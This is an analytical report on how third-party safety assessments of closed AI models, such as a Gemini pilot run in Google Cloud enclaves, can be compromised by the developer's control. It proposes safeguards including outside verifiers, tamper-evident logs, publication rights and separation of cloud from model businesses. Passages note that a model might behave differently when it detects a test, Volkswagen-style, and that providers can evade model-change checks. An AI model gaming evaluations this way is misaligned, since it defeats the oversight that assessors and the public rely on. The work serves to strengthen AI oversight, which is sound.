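Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, and congressional investigators quoted by Good Morning America concluded that this had helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The investigators' final report, quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), attributes the crashes partly to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

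The committee's majority staff wrote that report, and the head of the FAA denied that the system was broken, though he conceded that it could improve. The case also lacks a comparison group. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. The FAA might well have missed the problem even if it had done all the work itself.

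Boeing affected what the FAA examined closely by describing MCAS as a minor addition. It did not have to falsify a test result or pressure an inspector, which seems to be the most relevant point for AI. An assessor of a closed model depends on the developer in much the same way, because the developer knows what has changed since the last version and which parts are likely to fail. The assessor is in some respects worse off, because the FAA employed its own engineers and could legally ground the 737 MAX, while AVERI could do neither with Gemini.

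Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification of the 737 MAX had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, found this "mind-boggling", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. An AI company could likewise comply with every clause of a standard while its model had a fault that nobody had thought to cover in the standard.

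### A car that knew when it was in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years, although regulators did not depend on the company for money or jobs. The weakness was in the test, which runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a standard sequence of speeds, with nobody turning the steering wheel. This makes the test repeatable, but also easy to recognise. Transport and Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* explains that Volkswagen's software could identify when the car was being tested and reduce the harmful exhaust. The car polluted far more on the road than in the test.

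The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, uncovered this fraud by accident while trying to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet the stricter American limits. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who tested three cars in a laboratory and on the road in the spring of 2013. For the road tests, they fitted the cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. Fortune (2015) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs.

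The road tests worked because Volkswagen controlled little of them. The researchers could drive an ordinary car wherever they liked and measure its exhaust with their own instruments. The software did not detect a test, so the car ran as it would for a customer. Green Car Reports notes that the cheating had gone on for more than six years, and that American rules did not require road tests at the time.

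A large discrepancy still did not prove cheating. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the research centre that did the tests, the team submitted its final report in May 2014. Volkswagen then announced a voluntary recall, and in September 2015 its engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a "defeat device". The company eventually acknowledged that 11 million vehicles worldwide had similar software, DW reported. Even with good measurements, getting an explanation took nearly 16 months and a regulator with legal powers.

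Anyone can test a model with open weights on computers they choose, much as an independent tester can drive a Volkswagen on the road. A closed model runs only on computers its developer has chosen, so even an assessor who poses as an ordinary customer has to send the test questions there.

A sealed enclave on the developer's cloud does not solve this problem, because an assessment in a special environment is easy to tell apart from everyday use. The problem is also harder in one way than it was at Volkswagen. Engineers there had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, and they left evidence that investigators could find. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it.

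### Google's audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to the situation in AI because it covers some of the same companies. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo a yearly outside audit, and five of the first 19 services subject to this requirement were Google's. Auditors check whether each service follows the law's rules, for example on advertising, protecting children and managing risks to society.

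Article 37 of the DSA requires an auditor to have the necessary expertise and no conflicts of interest, and bars it from accepting a fee that depends on the result. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the 12 months before the audit. It must also promise not to sell any in the 12 months after the audit, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the law. No auditor can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

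But the company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, define an auditor as an organisation that the audited company has contracted. Gujarat's old system had the same arrangement, with a much shorter limit of three years, and false reports were common. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small Indian laboratory, so I would expect much less outright fabrication. Still, Gujarat is a reason to doubt that a time limit achieves much by itself.

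Three of the world's four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, adds that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms. EY audited all five Google services. Zornetta's count of the auditors' conclusions on each legal requirement includes the following:

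| Service | Auditor | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | EY | 70 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Play | EY | 58 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Google Search | EY | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google Shopping | EY | 62 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 |
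| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google's services therefore complied fully with 284 of 301 requirements, or 94%, and failed two outright. The auditors found some fault with every service except Wikipedia, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures don't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient, a distinction that the re-checks in Gujarat made possible.

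### What do critics say about these audits?

The DSA does not define in detail what counts as compliance with its broader duties. Auditors often judged a company against benchmarks the company had set for itself, and relied heavily on its own documents. The YouTube audit that Google (2024) published opens with a statement by Google's managers about how far the service complies. Accounting audits also normally start with a claim by managers, which the auditor then checks, but accountants have shared rules for what the claim should contain.

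*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the platforms' algorithms, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It argues that auditors were using techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, on systems that change constantly. It recommends creating simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them. It also cites a study of TikTok that shows why a company's explanations are not enough. The app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

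X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known example of a company replacing a critical auditor. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round of audits, was the only auditor to conclude that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X did not follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on matters the European Commission is already investigating. BDO followed this advice, so X got no new verdict on the points FTI had criticised.

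Albert sees this as a sign that platforms may be able to capture the audits. He notes that the law allows a change of auditor, and nobody outside X can be sure of its reasons. FTI was not strict on every point. According to Zornetta, it found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, though the Commission had preliminarily found the opposite. The only other service to change auditors was AliExpress, which moved from KPMG to FTI.

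By contrast, being paid by a client evidently did not stop one auditor, FTI, from repeating an unwelcome conclusion. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking the age of all its users, and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The law probably helped, because Pornhub could replace its auditor but could not legally go without one or keep the report secret. Google could have done either in the Gemini pilot.

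The audits will soon cover an AI product directly. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional requirements. OpenAI will then have to choose and pay an auditor every year. The Commission is also evaluating the DSA and began collecting evidence on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists several parts of the law that the Commission will examine, such as complaint systems and codes of conduct. The list does not include the audits, but it may be incomplete.

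## Which changes to the assessment itself would reduce the conflict?

Google could have less power over its next assessment without giving up its cloud, its models or its place in MLCommons. Researchers, assessors and companies have proposed safeguards that change the test procedure, the contract, the assessor's funding or the company's internal rules. Several cost almost nothing, but most of those that would limit Google's power require its agreement.

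### An outside verifier

In the pilot, Google verified its own enclave. It also supplied the correct hashes for comparison, a role Google Cloud's documentation calls the reference value provider.

*Innovate with Confidential Computing* (Kolga and Lo, 2025) describes how a customer can replace Google's verifier with Intel's. The enclave sends its evidence to Intel's free service, which returns a signed token if the evidence passes. Customers can also keep their data, or the key to it, on another company's cloud until the enclave has passed its check. AVERI could therefore keep the key to its prompts on Amazon's cloud and release it only after Intel had verified the enclave.

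With this arrangement, Google could no longer approve a fake enclave by itself. Google still supplies the correct hashes, however, so Intel's (2025) claim that its service "removes Google from the trust boundary" is too strong. Customers also have to read the token carefully. During a trial period, Intel issued tokens even when the software did not match Google's hashes, and only a label inside the token revealed the mismatch. Intel planned to stop issuing tokens for mismatched software when the trial ended.

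It is unclear whether AVERI could use the service for a test like the pilot. In July 2025, Kolga and Lo listed the service only for Google's C3 machines, but the pilot ran on an A3, which has the GPU that Gemini needed.

### Rebuilding the software, or letting someone else read it

Outsiders cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Software projects sometimes avoid this problem by publishing the signature as a separate file. Anyone can then build the unsigned software, attach the signature and compare hashes. Google would have to change its build process, but the change looks like ordinary engineering.

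A successful rebuild proves that the software came from the public source code, but someone still has to read that code to find out whether it is harmless. Rebuilding also can't verify the parts of Gemini's code that Google keeps secret.

Escrow might help with those parts. In business software, a supplier often deposits its source code with a neutral agent so that customers can get it if the supplier goes bankrupt. For an assessment, the agent would compile the deposited code, check that the compiled code's hash matched the one in the attestation, and look for anything that could send the prompts out of the enclave. The agent would tell AVERI only whether it had found a problem.

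The agent might miss a well-hidden function, and it would have its own conflict of interest if Google chose and paid it. It would also hold a copy of valuable code. It would be safer for the agent to read the code on Google's premises and take nothing away. Brundage and colleagues describe a precedent from company mergers, in which "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions that the information could improperly influence.

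### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The strongest way to ensure that customers get the audited model is to serve them from an enclave that runs only that model, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed. Google would have to serve Gemini this way, and the confidential platform it built with Apple suggests that it could.

A cheaper option is to let an auditor compare the hash of the tested model file with the hash of the file on Google's ordinary servers. The auditor would also have to compare the filters and instructions around the model. This would catch a substitution in place on the day of the visit, but not one made a week later.

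Statistical comparison needs the least cooperation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as part of a moderately thorough audit, and mention stampr-AI, a project that monitors models for changes through their public interfaces. A determined provider could evade such tests, as Cai and colleagues showed, but the tests would probably catch a careless mistake.

A match is useful only while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse after a significant change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as significant.

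### Fixing the plan before the test

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a government view of how outside evaluators should work. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Singapore. The guidance is for automated tests of what models can do, but much of it also applies to safety tests with human judges, like AVERI's.

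The network recommends preregistration. Before setting up the model, evaluators write down their planned experiments and draft the results report, and have both reviewed and approved. If AVERI had done this, its draft would have contained a blank space for the violation rate, and leaving the rate out later would have been a visible change of plan.

The network also warns evaluators not to adjust their method on the same questions that produce the final score. As a rough guide, it suggests adjusting on 70–80% of a test's questions and using the other 20–30% for the final score. AVERI could improve on this split by making its adjustments on AILuminate's thousands of public practice prompts and saving all the secret prompts for the final test.

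A fixed plan makes it harder for a company to drop a topic or change the scoring after seeing a bad result. The company can still negotiate a narrow plan, and it can run tests without disclosing them unless someone outside the company keeps a public register of every test that starts, including those that never finish.

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to be free to change their scope when they discover a serious problem they had not planned to look for. A reasonable rule would let the assessor add tests at any time, with a recorded reason, but not remove one at the company's request.

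### Logs that nobody can quietly change

The network advises evaluators to keep full logs, with the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. To make a log tamper-evident, the software adds a hash to each entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash from the previous entry, and H is the hash function. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A third party that regularly receives the latest hash can therefore detect the change without seeing the contents. AVERI could keep the prompts and answers to itself, and an outsider would still have proof that neither side had edited the record.

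The log should also record when the enclave started and stopped, and which code the parties approved. Enclaves can already produce some of this evidence. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in the 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic, the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

Brundage and colleagues mention tamper-evident logs only for their most demanding kind of audit, which would cover a company's whole infrastructure. The logs would be cheap for a single test and would stop the company from altering or losing records later, but they could not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

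### A right to publish

A contract signed before the findings are known can give the assessor the right to publish them. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and add context, with its objections on the record, and would send disputes about redactions to arbitration. If a company refused access without a good reason, the assessor would draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can.

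The proposal is weaker on publication than on access. It would let the company publish its own summary of the report, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. SecureBio's principles and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI give the assessor more control over publication.

For the pilot, the contract should have let AVERI publish the number of prompts, the violation rate and its margin of error. MLCommons would also have had to agree, because its rules prohibit unofficial results. A right to publish would not harm Google if the result were good. But AVERI would still have its strongest reason for caution, since Google could decline to work with it again.

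### Barriers inside the company

Google could also apply clean teams to its own staff. It would forbid employees with access to the test machines from sharing anything about those machines with the Gemini team. The people who run the verification service would report to a manager with no responsibility for Gemini. Google's representatives at MLCommons would not work on assessments of Google's models.

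The last rule might have kept William Isaac and Madeleine Elish out of the pilot, because both were involved in Google's early support for the MLCommons benchmark. The drawback of excluding such people is that few employees understand both the benchmark and the model.

Barriers like these would make casual leaks less likely and protect employees who refuse an improper request. But they are a weak defence if the company as a whole decides to cheat, because every team at Google ultimately answers to the same chief executive. Outsiders also could not tell whether the barriers worked unless an auditor checked them.

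### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing for Tech Policy Press, propose that an industry fund choose and pay assessors, so that no company hires its own assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide who qualified as an assessor. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

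With the fund, an assessor's next fee would no longer depend on a good result. The fund might be even more useful for replacing free computing, the tie between assessor and firm that owning a cloud strengthens most. If a fund paid for METR's computing, for example, METR would no longer need the companies to donate it.

The fund could also assign assessors at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, but the fund would have to draw from the few organisations with the right expertise for each test. A voluntary fund also cannot force Google to admit the assessor it picks. A company that disliked the choice could withhold its model or leave the fund.

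Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. The Forum is an industry body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, so the fund would need strong rules to keep its donors from influencing its choices. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, such as insurers, regulators and business customers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, but they think the evidence is too limited to recommend any one funding model.

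### Testing the assessors again

The fund could re-test some models with a different assessor, chosen at random and without warning to the first. Suppose that it re-tests 20% of assessments, the share of readings that the researchers re-checked in Gujarat. An assessor that has been too lenient in five assessments then has a 67% chance of at least one re-test:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

If a re-test reveals leniency only half the time, the chance that someone finds out falls to 41%. That may still worry an organisation whose reputation is its main asset.

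A second team's result would be harder to interpret than a repeat measurement of chimney smoke. Suppose the first team finds violations in 4% of 1,000 answers and the second in 6% of another 1,000. The difference is about two standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. But the second team might have used harder prompts or stricter judges. A re-test should include some of the first team's answers so that both teams judge the same material.

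*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that replication can reveal errors in the original test. It adds that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the first test, which are often hard to get. The company would have to keep the tested version available for a few months, even if it had stopped selling it.

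### What would accreditation require?

An accredited assessor has shown a recognised body that it is competent and impartial. International standards for this already exist in other industries. ISO/IEC 17020 covers organisations that carry out inspections, for example of lifts or pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition divides them into three types:

| Type | Relationship to the things it inspects | Whom it may work for |
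|---|---|---|
| A | Has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining them | Anyone |
| B | Is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does some of these things | Only its own organisation |
| C | Belongs to such an organisation, but different people make and inspect any given item | Its own organisation and others |

AVERI could plausibly qualify as type A, because it does not make or sell models. A team at Google that tested Gemini would be type B at best. Google's verification service, which checks Google's machines for outside customers, most resembles type C, although the standard was not written with attestation in mind. Intel would not be type A either, because it designs the processor it vouches for.

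According to a note in the standard, an inspection body may use equipment that belongs to someone else, even the manufacturer of the thing it is inspecting, but the inspection body alone is responsible for whether that equipment is suitable. Under this rule, AVERI could have used Google's machines but could not have excused a faulty result by saying it had relied on Google's verifier.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, a certifier may not design, make or distribute the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. The people who examine a product may not also decide whether to certify it. The certifier also needs a way to safeguard its impartiality, such as a committee on which no single interest predominates. A firm like Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's products, would have difficulty meeting these rules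 if it wanted to certify Claude. MLCommons, whose board is mostly company employees, might struggle to meet the balance requirement if it wanted accreditation to certify models.

Accreditation would exclude some unsuitable assessors, but it would not remove the incentive to please the client, because both standards let the client choose and pay the assessor.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that standard processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several grades of qualification, and a body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. They model this body on the one that has overseen US accountants since the Enron scandal, and suggest that much of its board should come from outside both AI and auditing to reduce the risk of industry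 capture.

Even an accredited assessor can do good work on the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

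### How much could each kind of audit detect?

A bank that reads "independently assessed" cannot tell whether the assessment took three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; access to several versions of a model through an interface, with a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
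| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

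The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 mainly requires assessors to disclose their conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the assessed company must pay for the assessment.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and they expected the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. METR's work inside Anthropic has since come close to AAL-2 in some respects.

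The Gemini pilot does not fit neatly into this scheme. It protected secrets with hardware attestation, which the scheme lists under AAL-4, but there is no sign that AVERI got the several model versions or switchable safety filters that come with AAL-1. AAL-4 also requires several teams to check the company with "no shared dependencies", and two teams that both relied on Google's cloud and verifier would share a large dependency.

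### The Gemini pilot, redesigned

Suppose Google and its partners repeat the pilot with these safeguards. In the table, "now" means that existing tools are enough and that Google would not have to give up more than it did in the pilot.

| Step | Change from the pilot | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the assessor | An outside body assigns one at random from those qualified, and pays it | Google's consent, and a body to do it |
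| 2. Choose the model | Google submits its current Flash-Lite and a larger model | Google's consent; engineering for the larger model |
| 3. Fix the plan | The assessor registers the topics, number of prompts, scoring rules and a draft report | Now |
| 4. Sign the contract | The assessor may publish the result, whatever it is | Google's consent, and MLCommons' |
| 5. Start the enclave | The assessor rents it, and a third party receives the hashes of the log | Now |
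| 6. Verify the enclave | Intel's service checks it, and the key to the prompts stays outside Google until then | Now, if the service supports the machine; otherwise engineering |
| 7. Check the operating system | An outsider rebuilds it and compares hashes | Engineering |
| 8. Check Gemini's secret code | A clean team reads it at Google | Google's consent |
| 9. Run the test | The assessor asks the enclave and the public service the same harmless questions, and uses the secret prompts only in the enclave | Now |
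| 10. Judge the answers | Two people judge each answer separately, and the report states how often they agreed | Now |
| 11. Publish | The report gives the violation rate, the margin of error and any changes to the plan | Google's consent, given in step 4 |
| 12. Test again | A second team repeats part of the test with unused prompts | Google's consent |

AVERI could have taken steps 3, 9 and 10 largely on its own. They would have made the test better documented and its score easier to trust, but would not have limited Google's power much. Google would have to agree to nearly all the changes that would limit its power, such as letting someone else choose the assessor or giving up control over publication.

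If Google agreed to only one of these changes, the right to publish the result would probably help readers most. The missing result matters more to a bank than the pilot's technical gaps do. MLCommons wants to reuse its prompts, so it would benefit more from checking the secret code.

Google could make step 8 unnecessary by rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only approved operations, as Trask and colleagues intended. The rewrite might be worth the work if Google planned dozens of such tests.

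### Security, trade secrets and cost

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. It wants companies to give assessors only the information they need, and only after the assessors have shown they can protect it. The security concern is serious, because someone who stole a leading model's weights could remove its safeguards.

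Most steps in the redesign give outsiders no access to the weights. Intel's verifier and the third party that keeps the log receive only hashes. The clean team would see sensitive code, but it could work at Google on Google's computers. Publishing a violation rate does not require publishing dangerous answers. The security argument is much stronger against AAL-3, which would let auditors examine everything.

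Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an expert who has read Gemini's code cannot forget it. Google could reasonably ask members of a clean team not to work for a competitor for a year or two. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI, and many of them might refuse. Google could instead use a security firm such as NCC Group, which has already tested Confidential Space for Google.

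The cost would be small for a company like Google. The lower estimate for an AAL-2 audit is $1 million, which Google Cloud takes in about every four minutes at its recent rate of revenue. A $10 million contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pay for about ten such audits. A start-up might find even AAL-1 too expensive, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might give up on a product rather than pay for an audit. But start-ups rarely own the cloud on which an assessor tests their models, so they do not need all the safeguards that Google does.

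Skilled people may be scarcer than money. A second team, a clean team and an outside rebuilder would all draw on the same small group of experts, and time they spent on Gemini would not be available for other models. The network does not say which of its recommendations an evaluator with few resources should follow first. For a test on the assessed firm's own cloud, the least demanding sensible start would be a registered plan, an outside verifier and a contract that guarantees publication.

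## Should cloud and model businesses be separated, or tests moved elsewhere?

Even with an outside verifier and a right to publish, the next Gemini test would still run on Google's computers. Stronger remedies would move the test to someone else's machine, restrict how Google runs its cloud, or stop one company from owning both a cloud business and a model business. People who support these remedies usually want more competition, and a remedy that makes cloud services cheaper for customers may not help an assessor.

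### Testing on a rival's cloud

Suppose AVERI repeats the Gemini test on Microsoft's Azure, where the 2024 rehearsal took place. It could work like this:

1. AVERI rents the enclave and sets its network rules.
2. The chip makers' services verify the hardware. AVERI and Google both check the software hashes.
3. Google sends its weights and code into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
4. AVERI closes that connection. From then on, Azure's network lets the enclave exchange data only with AVERI.
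5. AVERI sends its prompts and receives the answers.
6. The enclave shuts down.

The fourth step would largely solve the pilot's hardest problem, that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. If a hidden function copied the prompts, it would have no way to send them to Google. AVERI could set the same rules on Google Cloud, but Google would be enforcing them. Microsoft would also have its own records of when the machine ran, and Google could not alter those records.

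Google would have less reason to like this arrangement. Microsoft makes competing models, so it might want Gemini's weights, and because it owns the machine, it could attempt a physical attack on the enclave. But OpenAI and Anthropic already run their most valuable models on competitors' computers.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google might also go easy on each other if they took turns hosting the tests. A smaller provider without a leading model would have less reason to. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that other cloud providers are significantly weaker than these three in AI computing. But the pilot needed only one GPU, which a small provider could supply.

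This remedy needs no new law and would make a test more objective, but Google would still choose the model and could refuse to publish the result.

### How hard is it to move a model?

Copying the weights is fairly easy. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 27 minutes.

The difficulty is keeping the copy safe. Google could send the weights encrypted and withhold the key until the enclave had passed its checks, as AVERI could with its prompts. But the copy would still give attackers another enclave to try to break, and Google's security team would have no control over the building or its staff.

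Chips are another obstacle. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips. The US Federal Trade Commission noted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that customers could not buy these chips and could use them only through the company's own cloud. A model that runs only on Google's chips therefore has to stay on Google's cloud, unless Google sells the chips more widely or rewrites its software to run on other chips.

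Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does not have this problem, since it ran on an NVIDIA chip in the pilot. But Trask and colleagues mention that Google loaded security settings along with the weights, which suggests the software might need changes before running on another company's cloud. An adapted version could behave slightly differently from the one customers use, so the assessor would need to compare the two on harmless questions.

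Size is the most serious limit for the best models. The minimum number of GPUs needed just to hold a model is:

GPUs = parameters × bytes per parameter / memory per GPU

The pilot's GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters would need at least 25 of these GPUs, and one with five trillion would need at least 125. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Newer GPUs hold more, but a very large model still needs many of them.

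Renting the GPUs would not be very expensive. If each cost $3 an hour, a two-day test on 25 of them would cost $3,600. Protecting data as it moves between so many chips would be harder. The pilot did not attempt this, so it doesn't show that a neutral host could already test Google's largest model this way.

### Computers that belong to the public or the assessor

An assessor could also buy its own machine. A GPU like the one in the pilot costs tens of thousands of dollars, a small part of the cost of a serious audit. AVERI would then not have to trust any cloud provider with its prompts, and no provider could switch the test off.

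But running the tests on hardware that AVERI physically controls would reverse the pilot's imbalance, because Google would have to rely on a small non-profit to guard its weights against thieves. That may be acceptable for a budget model, but it would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a weapon, unless AVERI had much better security than most non-profits can afford.

A government institute is a more plausible host. It can use secure buildings and vetted staff, and it does not sell a chatbot. Some governments also have enough computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, more than 200 times the 25 in the example, and the British AI institute has had priority access to the national computing programme behind it. But Isambard's main processors are also NVIDIA's, and the pilot's method depends on an Intel or AMD enclave. It is unclear whether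 the same protection would work there without substantial new engineering.

Researchers also compete for time on public supercomputers. An institute that gets a model ten days before its release can't wait in a queue, so it would need some machines reserved for assessments. A government that wants its national AI industry to succeed might also prefer not to publish a bad result, so the right to publish would matter as much on a public machine as on Google's.

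Public computing also has support among scholars who worry about monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), includes "public options" among its remedies, meaning government services that people can use instead of private ones, such as public libraries. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* goes further and discusses a nationalised supply of computing if other measures fail. Assessments would need only a much smaller version. A few dozen well-protected machines could host many tests, with almost no effect on competition in the cloud market.

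### Equal-treatment duties

A law could let a company keep both its cloud and model businesses but require it to treat its cloud customers equally. Amazon would have to offer Anthropic the same prices, capacity and technical support as it gives the team that makes Nova. *Essential Platforms* (Guggenberger, 2020) proposes first banning platforms from discriminating or favouring their own products, and later forcing them to work with competing platforms. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* proposes similar duties for AI, modelled on the regulation of railways and utilities.

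Such a duty would help when a cloud company hosts a test of a rival's model. Amazon could not lawfully slow down a test of Claude or run it on older machines. It would help less with a test of the company's own model, because Google, for example, has no reason to treat Gemini worse than Claude.

Lawmakers could write similar rules for assessors. For example, the law could require Google to offer assessors the more verifiable platform it built for Apple, on reasonable terms. It could also bar a company from giving an assessor a different model than the one it sells, unless the assessor agrees.

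To enforce these rules, a regulator would have to detect a secretly substituted model, which is the same technical problem that assessors already face. A company can also comply by treating everyone equally badly. If Google gives no customer a way to verify which Gemini model they are using, it does not discriminate against assessors by giving them no way either.

### The case for separation

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, makes the best-known argument for stronger measures in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Some digital platforms control access to a market and also sell their own goods in it, so they compete with businesses that depend on them. Khan argues that this conflict of interest lets a dominant platform entrench its position, hold back competitors and stifle innovation.

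Her remedy has a long history in the United States. In 1906, for instance, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could charge other mines more or delay their coal. Khan finds that lawmakers separated businesses for several reasons besides fair competition, including resilience, media diversity and ease of administration.

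Ease of administration is the reason for separation most relevant to AI assessments. To enforce an equal-treatment rule, a regulator has to examine many separate decisions and guess at the firm's motives. To enforce a ban on owning both businesses, it mostly has to check who owns what. Similarly, an assessor who uses a cloud provider with no stake in the model does not have to investigate whether the provider favoured that model.

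Narechania and Sitaraman apply related ideas to AI. In the LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Both argue that power is concentrated within layers and across them, as when one company owns a cloud and a model. They want governments to use the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which includes equal-treatment duties and limits on which businesses a company may combine. In their 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they warn that monopoly can distort markets, harm users and threaten national security.

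None of this is mainly about assessment. Khan's argument concerns dominant platforms, but Google's conflict of interest in a test of Gemini doesn't depend on dominance. Google would have the same power over the test if its cloud had only a handful of customers. A law that applies only above a certain market share could therefore miss the companies that matter most to an assessor.

### One owner or two?

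Under functional separation, one company still owns both businesses but must run them as separate units. Since 2006, the British telephone company BT has run its network through a unit called Openreach, so that competitors can use it on the same terms as BT's own retail business. Google Cloud could likewise have its own board, accounts and computer systems, and managers whose pay depended only on the cloud's results. A regulator would enforce the arrangement, which makes it stronger than barriers that Google sets up and polices itself.

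The managers of such a unit would gain more from outside customers' trust than from a good score for Gemini, so they would probably resist an informal request to look at an assessor's prompts. But the same shareholders would still own both units, and any attestation from Google Cloud would come from the assessed firm's sister company.

Structural separation would require Google to sell or spin off either its cloud business or its model business. If that had happened before the pilot, the operating system and the verification service would have come from a company that did not own Gemini. AVERI would still have had to trust that company, but Google could not have faked an enclave without outside help.

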